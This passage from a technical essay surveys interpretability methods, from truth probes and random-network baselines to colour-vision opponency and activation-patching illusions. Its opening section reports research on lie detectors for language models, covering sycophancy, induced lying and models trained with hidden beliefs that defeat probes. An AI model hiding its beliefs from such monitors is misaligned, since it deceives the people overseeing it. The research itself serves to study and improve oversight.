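Poulis and colleagues also tested probes on statements that take more steps to check than the training statements. A probe trained on statements about which of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements that listed five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information. Probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and worse still with three. The harder statements are also longer, so length may be part of the cause.

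Putting a question before the statement, such as "Is the following correct?", also changed the probes. For simple facts, probes trained with and without the question were almost perpendicular. Small cosines are common in 4,096 dimensions, so the transfer tests are stronger evidence. Probes trained without the question lost accuracy when the researchers added it, sharply in some layers. But the question could also help, since a probe trained on single sums separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly when the prompt contained a question.

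*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares several kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional, with two kinds of lying in Llama-3.3-70B: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and "expectation-inverted" lying, in which the usual expectation of honesty is reversed. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 within its own domain. Probes trained on either kind of lying failed on the kinds of truth, and the one trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28, well below chance. Transfer between sycophancy and the kinds of truth was better in base models than in chat-trained models, so chat training seems to move the sycophancy direction away from the others.

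A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, and the paper concludes that domain-general truth directions exist. They do exist as readouts, but that doesn't show that the domains share a truth signal. Suppose a network codes empirical truth along (1, 0) and sycophantic lying separately along (0, 1). A probe with weights (1, 1) still classifies both correctly when only one of them varies at a time. With thousands of dimensions and a handful of domains, some direction will usually work for all of them unless noise prevents it. A better test of a shared truth signal is whether the joint probe also works on a domain left out of its training.

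*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) reports that joint training on varied datasets can improve transfer, but still describes transfer as difficult. It cites evidence that truth probes are sensitive to paraphrases and even typing errors. Researchers also disagree about whether a single direction is enough. Some find that simple linear methods match more complex probes, while others report gains from small non-linear networks.

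Perfect transfer can mislead too. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to distinguish honest answers from lies about 12 facts in each of three subjects, geography, science and history. Each probe was trained on one subject and had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But *Rift* warns that the honest and lying answers may differ in surface structure, which the probes could have learned instead of deception. If that difference is the same in every subject, a probe that learned it would also transfer.

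A harder test uses models that lie without a prompt telling them to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which Cooney verified by reading the models' written reasoning. The detectors were two activation probes, a classifier based on the model's output probabilities, and a judge that reads the model's reasoning. All four did better with more capable models when a prompt induced the lies, across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Both probes and the output-probability classifier did much worse on the 13 trained models. The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

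## Comparison with untrained networks

A lie detector's AUROC of 0.95 is hard to interpret until we know what the same method scores on a system known to lack the structure researchers are looking for. If the method gives a positive result there too, only the difference between the two results counts as evidence. For hue cancellation, the identity network is such a system, because it gives a red-green curve without having a red-green unit.

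Bayes' rule gives the value of a result:

odds after = odds before × P(result if the structure is present) / P(result if it is absent).

If a method reports a feature 90% of the time when it is there and 60% of the time when it isn't, a positive result multiplies the odds that the feature is there by only 1.5. In the simulated hue cancellation, networks with and without an opponent code both produce the curve, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds don't change. The curve is therefore not evidence for or against an opponent code in the brain.

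The control system also has to go through the same procedure as the real one. Vila-Tomás and colleagues had their networks match a grey, so the identity network is an exact control for a matching experiment but a looser one for Jameson and Hurvich's experiment.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging control in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, but only by chance. Testing 10,000 locations at the 5% level produces about 500 false positives, and correcting for the number of tests removes most of them. The identity network's red-green curve is a different kind of error, because no statistical correction or amount of extra data would remove it.

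### Saliency maps with random weights

An early use of this control in AI concerned saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a map explaining a network should change when the network's weights change. For example, a gradient-based explanation of the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so it changes with the weights. The team replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either in a single layer or layer by layer until the whole network was random, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

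The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that some popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps hardly depended on the weights or the training data. Such maps can still look convincing, since a drawing of the edges in a photograph also outlines the object and doesn't require a trained network.

Failing the test isn't conclusive, because if a photograph contains one prominent object, a good map of a trained network and a meaningless map of a random one may both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided Backpropagation now passed, since its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the random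 network's maps. Passing can also mislead. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised, and suggested that random weights may make a network's gradients noisier, in which case a map could change just because of the noise.

### Probes trained on arbitrary labels

A probe can be accurate because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the network. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe meant to identify parts of speech. It could learn a label for each word's activations, such as "verb" for "walk", without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

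Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training a second probe on arbitrary labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might be an adjective throughout, and "the" a verb. It matters that the random label belongs to the word and not to the occurrence. If every occurrence had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels in new sentences, and the control would always come out at chance. With one label per word, a probe that memorises words also does well on new sentences. Hewitt and Liang defined

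selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In one study, linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one argument for keeping probes simple.

Selectivity can also be misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to an assumption behind control tasks, that activations can't encode a random labelling. But activations usually identify the word, and the word determines its random label. A high score on a control task may therefore come from the activations as well as from the probe.

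Recent studies design the control around the specific shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers copy it into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a vector's position. One control gives every vector at the same position the same random label. A second shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, so that position still predicts success but nothing else does. On average, the real probes' AUROC was about 0.26 higher than the second control's in Qwen 2.5 7B and about 0.28 higher in LLaMA 3.1 8B, which shows that they used more than position.

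*Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training. It requires a comparison with random labels and with the best classifier that can be built from surface differences between the seen and unseen questions. *Rift* needs the same comparison for its honest and lying answers.

### Probes on a hundred random networks

Control tasks keep the network and change the labels. Méloux and colleagues keep the labels and change the network. They give B copies of the network random weights, train a probe on each, and calculate

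p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With B = 100, a trained network that beats every copy gets p = 1/101, or about 0.01.

They tried this on three tasks that researchers often probe. The first was identifying the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's layers. Every layer of the trained network did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers were starting to score higher. A random network passes on enough information about input words such as "awful" for a probe to use, so this result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment.

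The second task was parts of speech, where only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. In the third, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. Earlier work had treated success at this as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. Méloux and colleagues randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before any layer acts. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end. The trained layers did only modestly better than the random ones, so most of the "map" was already in the embeddings. The gain from training the layers is still real. It was about 25 standard deviations at the final layers, because the random copies all score nearly the same.

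A network can have a higher raw score than another even though training improved it less. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares trained and random versions of models that read brain-wave recordings. On one task, the trained BIOT model had an AUROC of 0.836, and a random version had 0.835. On another task, the trained REVE model had an AUROC of 0.767, and its random versions averaged 0.574. Training therefore added 0.001 to BIOT's score and 0.193 to REVE's, though the BIOT comparison used a single random network.

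### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

| Version | Embeddings | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
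| Step 0 | original starting values | original starting values |
| Fully randomised | random, same scale as trained | random, same scale as trained |
| Layers randomised | trained | random, same scale as trained |
| Noise control | new random vector at every occurrence of a token | trained |

A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then saw texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the description, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. Measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the activations were broadly similar, except for the noise control.

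The noise control helps to explain the result, because in every other version a token always enters the network as the same vector. Suppose each input combines a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random matrix W turns x into Wx = (WD)z, which has the same sparse z but new directions WD. An autoencoder can therefore find the same features after the random layer as before it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random non-linear layers make their inputs look sparser than they were, and they leave open which effect matters more.

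Many features in the random networks responded to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Stark". In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions, including one that covered economic growth and development. Heap and colleagues measured this range and found that it increased with depth only in the trained network. They conclude that average description scores miss how abstract a feature is, but they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from training. The description "the word 'trainers'" is correct for a feature in a random network, but it would be a mistake to attribute that feature to training.

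Other measures do separate trained from random networks. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders repeatedly on a trained GPT-2 and a random one. Many features recurred across runs on the trained network but few did on the random one, even though descriptions of the random network's features could still score well. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a network's own dimensions, without an autoencoder. The method found none of 175 features in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. The random networks still scored 0.60 to 0.68 on average, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained networks and 0.5 for chance. The paper attributes the excess over chance to similarities between input embeddings that the random layers preserve.

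### Random autoencoders on trained transformers

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the network. In one baseline, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. In a third, called "soft-frozen", the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They report that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

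The soft-frozen baseline is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. Random directions in a large activation space are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the soft-frozen features had plenty of room to learn.

The fully fixed directions are a cleaner test, with mixed results. In one setting, they predicted concepts as well as the trained autoencoder, with both scoring 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck. But the fixed directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained autoencoder. In another type of autoencoder, they explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for the trained version. The study is therefore strong evidence against the concept-prediction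 score and weaker evidence against the others. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

They also ran the opposite kind of control, using artificial activations they built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. A method that reports nothing on random networks could still miss most of the features in a trained one, and only a test with known features would reveal this.

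### When the scores are equal

A trained network may represent a feature even if a probe scores the same on the trained network as on an untrained one. Suppose the trained network has a unit for L − M, and the untrained one mixes the three cone responses by a random invertible matrix. A linear probe can read L − M perfectly from both, so the scores are equal even though only the trained network has the unit. Subtracting the untrained network's score therefore hides any feature the probe could already read from the input, including one that training has given its own unit.

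This problem is worst when the property is easy to read from the input. Méloux and colleagues suggest using a property that a probe can't read linearly from the tokens, so that a random network has little to pass on. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders revealed considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language differs because a concept often has its own rare word, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare or have its own symbol.

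In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), even untrained networks predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. Their average correlation was 0.162, compared with 0.355 for trained networks. Training improved the match, but a network's architecture and the images were enough to produce part of it.

### Which baseline for which claim

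The right comparison system lacks the one thing a researcher is claiming and shares as much as possible of everything else.

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The probe has not just memorised words | same activations, one random label per word |
| The probe reads more than surface differences | best classifier that sees only the surface |
| Training produced the information | same architecture, all weights random |
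| The layers added it to the embeddings | trained embeddings, random layers |
| Training on this task produced it | networks trained on other tasks |
| The autoencoder learned the directions | same network, random directions in the autoencoder |
| These axes are special | same activations, randomly rotated |

A baseline is too easy to beat if it removes structure that has nothing to do with what the network learned. *PhysSAE* (2026) tests whether networks trained to solve equations in physics contain particular physical quantities. Shuffling a quantity's values across space and time destroys its smoothness, so any smooth quantity beats the shuffled version, whatever the network has learned. The paper instead uses untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and counts a result only if it exceeds 95% of the results from those networks. *What Topological and Geometric Structure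 Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) reports that in models trained on gene activity, many signals that beat a simple shuffle disappeared under stricter controls. Genes that are active together tend to lie close together in such a model whether or not one regulates the other, so a fair control has to compare gene pairs that are active together equally often.

Claims about axes need the comparison in the last row of the table. A method that gives the same result before and after a random rotation, as matching to grey does, can't identify a network's axes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives a related example with linear CKA, a common measure of how similar two networks' activations are. CKA ignores which direction in one network corresponds to which in the other. When a random rotation scrambled a proposed correspondence, its predictions became worse than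 useless, but the CKA score stayed the same.

The same paper shows that a method can pass its controls and still fall well short. The researchers labelled each autoencoder feature by the next word that most often went with it, and accepted the label if the association was at least four times the word's normal rate. This rule rejected all 16 fake features, which included random directions and scrambled features. They then removed each of several hundred accepted features from the network and checked whether predictions of its word got worse by more than other predictions did. This happened for 45% of the features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often. The labels did far better than chance, but the test found no specific effect on the labelled word for more than half of them.

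## Recording, adaptation and intervention

Removing a feature and checking which predictions get worse gives a different kind of evidence from a probe's score, because it changes the system instead of only reading it. Two systems that hold the same information on different axes can give identical outputs when undisturbed, but make different errors when a part becomes noisy, fatigued or damaged. Vision scientists used such disturbances to look for the axes of colour vision decades before anyone edited the activations of a language model.

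### What noise and adaptation can reveal

Two systems that receive only the L and M cone responses could represent them differently, one as L and M and the other as L − M and L + M. Matching experiments can't distinguish between these systems.

When a system is noisy, its detection thresholds narrow down the possible codes. Suppose a system codes a small change in the light, Δ, as AΔ and then adds independent noise of the same size to each unit. It can detect the change if AΔ is long enough to stand out from the noise. Detection thresholds in many directions therefore give AᵀA, the matrix that determines the length of AΔ for every Δ, but not A itself, because rotating the code leaves all lengths the same. The two example systems differ only by a 45° rotation and a scale factor, so their thresholds follow the same pattern.

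Adaptation can distinguish the two systems. Suppose long stimulation halves the response of one unit. If the L unit in the first system adapts, a change in L alone becomes harder to see, while a change in M alone is as visible as before. If the L − M unit in the second system adapts, a change that raises L and lowers M loses the most visibility, while a change that raises both equally is as visible as before. Saturation has a similar effect, because a unit at its maximum response can't signal a further increase along its own direction.

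Adaptation multiplies the internal code by a diagonal matrix D, which is equivalent to replacing a change Δ with A⁻¹DAΔ. If the entries of D all differ, the only changes that keep their direction are those along the columns of A⁻¹, each of which drives only one unit. An experimenter who finds these directions has found the axes of the adapting stage, but not their scale. This works only if each unit adapts independently, which is a substantial assumption about the brain.

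### The cardinal directions

Krauskopf, Williams and Heeley ran such an experiment in *Cardinal directions of color space* (1982). Observers watched a coloured field flicker once per second for 30 seconds and then tried to detect a single brief pulse of colour. The flicker went equally far to both sides of the background colour, so on average it did not tint the field. Krauskopf, Williams and colleagues (1986), in *Higher order color mechanisms*, summarise the main results for changes of colour at constant brightness:

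| Flicker | Thresholds that rose | Thresholds that did not |
|---|---|---|
| L against M | all colour changes with an L–M component | changes in S alone |
| S alone | all colour changes with an S component | changes in L against M |
| any mixture of the two | all colour changes | none |

These two directions and a third for brightness became known as the cardinal directions. An identity network would not show the pattern, because its response to a light doesn't depend on earlier lights.

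The experiment also helped locate the fatigue. Flicker in brightness drives the cones too, but it did not raise the thresholds for colour, so the fatigue must occur after the visual system has combined the cone signals. Flicker shown to one eye raised thresholds in the other, which suggests that the fatigue occurs in the cortex, where signals from the two eyes meet.

### Recordings from macaque cells

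Derrington, Krauskopf and Lennie looked for the same axes in single cells of the macaque's lateral geniculate nucleus. According to the abstract of *Chromatic mechanisms in lateral geniculate nucleus of macaque* (1984), their method relies on the fact that any cell that adds and subtracts cone signals linearly has a set of lights that the experimenter can exchange for one another without producing a response. This set resembles an observer's equilibrium plane, but the experimenter finds it from the cell's lack of response, without any judgement of hue.

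Each cell responded best to modulation in one direction and not at all to modulation at right angles to it. In between, the response was proportional to the cosine of the angle from the best direction, so a response of 10 units in that direction would fall to about 5 at 60° from it. The opponent cells formed two classes, one for each of the comparisons described earlier, L–M and S.

This is much better evidence for an opponent code than the valence curves, because it concerns the signals that individual cells carry. It also matches the axes found in the flicker experiment, which involved no recording from cells. But Krauskopf and colleagues report that the geniculate cells showed no sign of fatigue. The fatigue must therefore occur later, at a stage that still keeps the two signals partly separate.

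What a recording shows also depends on the chosen stimuli. Lennie and Movshon (2005), in *Coding of color and form in the geniculostriate visual pathway*, explain that the cells comparing L with M respond well to both coarse coloured patterns and fine black-and-white ones. A researcher who showed only fine gratings could mistake such a cell for a brightness detector. Near the centre of the retina, the middle of a cell's receptive field gets its main input from a single cone, so the cell would be opponent even if its surround collected L and M signals indiscriminately. Opponency therefore doesn't require wiring that distinguishes L cones from M cones.

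The S-cone cells also do not fit neatly on a single axis. Cells that S cones excite are fairly common, while cells that S cones inhibit are rare and less sensitive. Many of these rarer cells combine S and M inputs in opposition to L.

### Where the unique hues fall

If the unique hues were the result of one channel responding while the other was silent, they would lie on the cardinal axes. Webster, Miyahara and colleagues (2000), in *Variations in normal color vision. II. Unique hues*, measured where they do lie. Fifty-one people saw brief coloured squares on a grey monitor and gave answers such as "too red" or "too green" while the hue changed, until the experimenters had found the point of balance. An angle of 0° means more L relative to M, 90° means more S, 180° means more M relative to L, and −90° means less S:

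| Unique hue | Average angle | Range across people |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0° | −9° to 12° |
| Blue | 145° | 121° to 163° |
| Green | 205° | 173° to 241° |
| Yellow | −50° | −71° to −31° |

Only red lies on an axis. The angles of the other hues depend on the relative scale of the two axes, which the researchers set using detection thresholds. But no rescaling can move yellow onto an axis, because it has both L–M and S components.

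Blue and yellow are 195° apart, close to the 180° of a straight line through grey. This fits the nearly flat red-green plane that Larimer and colleagues found. Red and green, which are both in yellow-blue equilibrium, are 205° apart, and the line between them was clearly bent for the six observers tested in more detail. The adaptable axes, the recorded cells and the hue judgements are therefore all evidence that vision compares cone signals, but they are not consistent about which comparisons define red, green, yellow and blue.

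A later stage could still compute each hue as a fixed ratio of the two cone-opponent signals. Differences between people in the strength of those signals would then shift several hues together. Webster and colleagues calculated from known variations in cone sensitivity that the yellow and blue settings should have a correlation of 0.99. The measured correlation was −0.24, which was not reliably different from zero. Sensitivity to the two axes didn't predict the hue settings either, although only six people took part in that comparison.

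After a person adapts to flicker along the L–M direction, a light that used to look pure yellow looks greenish, as one would expect if its L–M component had weakened. Perceived hue therefore depends on signals along these axes, or on later signals derived from them, even though the strength of the signals along these axes doesn't explain why people differ.

Webster's proposal that the visual system gradually corrects for its own peculiarities could reconcile the two findings. After surgeons replace a yellowed lens, patients at first see the world as very blue. Over weeks or months, the light that looks white to them shifts back towards the light they chose as white before the operation. Such a correction would hide lasting differences between people, but not a disturbance that an experimenter produced half a minute earlier.

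### Two colour directions or many

In 1986 Krauskopf and colleagues reanalysed the flicker data. If only two independent channels adapt, flicker at 20° should adapt the 0° channel more than the 90° channel, and thresholds should rise most at 0°. As the flicker direction turns, the largest rise should stay at 0° until both channels adapt equally, and then jump to 90°. In both observers' data, the largest rise instead followed the flicker direction around the circle. The researchers inferred that, besides the cardinal channels, there are mechanisms that prefer intermediate colours such as orange.

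A further experiment tested how well two observers could tell faint colours apart. If two channels detected everything and the observer knew only which channel had responded, colours at 45° and 135° would be indistinguishable whenever the 90° channel responded alone, because both drive it. On this model, observers who choose the correct one of two time intervals 75% of the time should get both the interval and the colour right on 62.5% of trials for a pair of cardinal colours, but on only 52% for an intermediate pair. The two observers did nearly as well with intermediate pairs as with cardinal ones. Of 40 data points for each observer, only 7 for one and 4 for the other fell on or below the line that the model predicted for intermediate pairs.

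Eskew (2009) reviewed more than twenty years of further work under the same title, *Higher order color mechanisms*, and found no consensus. Most of the evidence seemed to favour many mechanisms, but experiments that hide a coloured target in coloured noise gave conflicting results, and experiments on discrimination near threshold suggested very few. Eskew was a party to the dispute, since his own masking experiments had supported a small number of mechanisms.

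One of Eskew's criticisms closely resembles the objection to hue cancellation. In 2005 Hansen and Gegenfurtner asked observers to find a coloured rectangle in a texture of random colours, and averaged the random textures that led people to report it. The average resembled the target's colour, even for intermediate targets such as orange, which looked like evidence for an orange mechanism. Eskew points out that two cardinal mechanisms would give the same result. Each would detect the orange target on different trials, and the colours that triggered them would average to orange.

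The choice of coordinates also affects this dispute. Eskew notes that all the studies reporting many mechanisms plotted their colours in spaces based on cone excitations, while all those that failed to find them used other spaces, such as one in which each cone's change is a fraction of its background level. Many of these experiments test whether a target stays visible in noise at right angles to it. Stretching one axis changes which colours are at right angles, so the two groups were partly testing different pairs. A researcher's choice of space can therefore affect which stimuli are tested and how the results are interpreted, though it can't change the number of mechanisms.

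The moving peak does not prove that there are many channels, because two channels can produce similar effects if adaptation changes how they combine the cone signals instead of only scaling down each channel's response. In that case, the assumption that D is diagonal would be false, and the axes recovered from adaptation would not be those of fixed units.

Recordings make two fixed axes look unlikely in the cortex, though. Lennie and Movshon report that the cells in the primary visual cortex most sensitive to colour, perhaps 10% of those encountered, do not fall neatly into red-green and blue-yellow groups. Webster describes recordings at several cortical levels in which preferred colours vary much more widely than in the geniculate, with no clear sign that two channels re-emerge later. If many overlapping channels cover the hue circle, no light can drive just one of them, so a yellow can't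 look pure because it drives a single channel.

In their 2025 study *Temporal Evolution of Color Representations Measured with Magnetoencephalography*, Goddard and Mullen tracked colour responses over time by recording the magnetic fields around the heads of eight people. Each person completed more than 3,800 trials, viewing 14 hues at three brightness levels. The study compared the similarities between brain responses with three predictions, based on cone signals, perceived differences and colour names. All three correlated significantly with the data, but colours that differ in one of these respects usually differ in the others, so a correlation with any single prediction is weak evidence about the code. The part of the data that only one prediction could explain was more informative, and suggested that the responses first formed broad groups resembling colour categories and then separated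 finer differences within them. The same sequence appeared whether people were matching exact colours or categories.

### Afterimages and the cones

Textbooks often present afterimages as direct evidence of opponent channels. In this explanation, staring at red fatigues the red-green channel, and its response then shifts towards green. Christoph Witzel tested this in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* (2025), which is possible because adaptation in the cones would produce different afterimage colours from adaptation in opponent channels.

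If each cone type adapts by division, its response to grey after the eye has adapted to a coloured light is

(grey − light) / light,

calculated separately for L, M and S. If opponent channels adapt by subtraction, the afterimage is the coloured light's difference from grey with the sign reversed. Scale grey to (1, 1, 1) and take a yellowish light with cone responses (1.1, 0.8, 0.5). Division gives (−0.09, 0.25, 1.00), and subtraction gives (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5). Dividing by a small number makes the S response larger, so the afterimage shifts towards the cone type that the light stimulated least. Across all hues, the division model predicts that afterimages bunch around three colours instead of spreading evenly around the circle.

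People's matches did bunch in this way. In one experiment, ten observers, including Witzel, watched a grey disc move around a coloured ring and adjusted a second disc to match the afterimage on the first. Over 72 ring colours, the matches' deviations from the opponent hue correlated at 0.88 with the deviations that cone adaptation predicted. In another experiment, people called the afterimage of red "blue" and the afterimage of yellow "purple". A conference abstract, *Is human color perception complementary or opponent*, also attributes afterimages to adaptation in the separate cone pathways.

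Witzel concludes that afterimages originate in the photoreceptors. The colours of the afterimages are good evidence that adaptation acts separately along the L, M and S axes, but weaker evidence that it happens in the photoreceptors, because a later stage that still kept the three signals apart could adapt in the same way. Lennie and Movshon report that relatively little light adaptation occurs in the cones and that much of it shows up in recordings from horizontal cells, the next cells in the retina.

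Steady coloured light and coloured flicker therefore reveal different axes in the same visual system. Each set of axes describes the stage that the stimulus adapted, not the code of colour vision as a whole. Afterimages whose colours follow cone adaptation are compatible with red-green opponency in the geniculate.

### Ablation and patching

In an artificial network, a researcher doesn't need adaptation to change a unit's response. The researcher can use software to set the unit's activation to any value and run the remaining layers.

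In ablation, the researcher removes a signal, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If a unit normally varies between 8 and 10, setting it to zero puts the network in a state it never otherwise enters, so the damage may be a poor guide to the unit's normal role. Using the average reduces this problem. Ablation can also miss signals that have a backup. If the output is the larger of two units that both hold 1, removing one leaves the output at 1, and it drops to 0 only when both are removed.

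Activation patching replaces a signal with the value it had for another input. For example, a researcher can store one layer's activations while a model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, then copy them into the same layer while the model processes a similar sentence about the Colosseum. If the model completes the second sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activations carried information that the later layers use.

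Copying a whole layer doesn't depend on coordinates, but it also doesn't show which part of the layer mattered. To test one direction v, of length 1, the researcher changes only the component along it:

h′ = h + [v·(h_source − h)]v,

where h comes from the current input and h_source from the other one. The formula uses v twice, once to read the activations and once to write to them. As the earlier example of French and formality showed, recoding a network changes reading vectors and writing vectors differently. A patch along one vector in the original network may therefore need two different vectors in an equivalent recoded one. Intervening doesn't remove the choice of inner product.

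### Units that make some axes special

Many networks apply a function to each unit separately, such as setting negative values to zero, and this limits the choice of coordinates. Suppose two units hold (1, −1), which the function turns into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45° first gives (√2, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed what the network computes. The only invertible recodings that can be undone after this function without changing the result are those that reorder the units or multiply each by a positive number.

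When a layer applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, its units are privileged axes, so asking what one unit does is a question about the network and not just about the coordinates a researcher chose. A privileged axis need not have a simple meaning, because several features can share a unit. The residual stream of a language model has no such function acting on each coordinate. Training can still favour some of its coordinates, because the common training method Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which makes its result depend on the axes used to write the weights.

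Nerve cells have a similar limit because they can't fire at a negative rate. Eskew reaches a related conclusion from behaviour. People can tell a barely visible red from a barely visible green. If an observer knows only which mechanism responded, different mechanisms must have detected the two colours. Each may subtract one cone signal from another, but one responds to increases in the difference and the other to decreases. On this definition of a mechanism, Jameson and Hurvich's single red-green channel, which has positive and negative responses, has to become two channels.

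### The patching illusion

A successful patch can still give a wrong account of how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A network with three hidden units is enough to show it. For an input x, let the units hold

h = (x, 0, x), with output 2h₂ + h₃.

The output is x, and all of it comes through the third unit. The first unit also holds x, but it isn't connected to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

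For an input of 3, h = (3, 0, 3). Suppose we patch in the value from an input of 7 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two inputs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (5, 2, 3). The output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as for an input of 7. The patch read x from the first unit, which has no effect on the output, and wrote it to the second, which the network never uses. It did not change the third unit, which normally carries x to the output. From the output alone, a researcher would still naturally conclude that the network stores x along v.

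Splitting v into its parts shows this. The first unit has no effect on the output, so we can drop it and patch along (0, 1, 0). The second unit is zero for both inputs, so the output stays at 3. Makelov and colleagues found the same kind of effect in language models, both in recalling facts and in a task where the model has to work out which of two people a sentence should name next. They did not reject patching along directions, and in the naming task they also described a case where it worked, at a place in the model that earlier analysis had identified.

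In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

This reply doesn't change the arithmetic of the small network. The disagreement is largely about what an explanation has to achieve. If the aim is to control the output, v works perfectly, but v is wrong as a description of the route that information takes when nobody interferes, and the successful patch doesn't show otherwise. Researchers who want such a description need further tests, such as removing the part of a direction that later weights map to zero.

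### Alignment maps

Researchers also use patching to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. They choose an alignment map, which translates an activation vector into the algorithm's variables. They then exchange the value of one variable between two inputs and translate the result back into activations. The exchange counts as a success if the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

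An identity network can pass such a test for an opponent algorithm. Suppose it holds cone responses of (6, 4, 1), and the map translates them into L + M, L − M and S, giving (10, 2, 1). A second light has responses (5, 5, 1), so its L − M is 0. Replacing the first light's L − M with that 0 gives (10, 0, 1), which translates back to (5, 5, 1). Every later stage then behaves as if someone had set an L − M unit to zero, although the network has no such unit. The network would fail the test if the map could use only single units, because changing L or M alone also changes L + M.

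In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a far more general result. If the map can be any function, however complicated, then under certain assumptions it can align almost any network with almost any algorithm. The assumptions are roughly these:

- the possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one;
- different inputs still have different activation vectors at every layer;
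- the activations at each layer could lead to any of the possible outputs;
- the layers have enough room for the algorithm's variables;
- the network and the algorithm give the same answers to ordinary inputs.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If every input has its own activation vector, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the vector and compute the first steps of the algorithm itself. The output of those steps then looks like a variable found in the network. After an exchange, the map only has to produce some activation vector that leads to the required output, so the algorithm is in the map.

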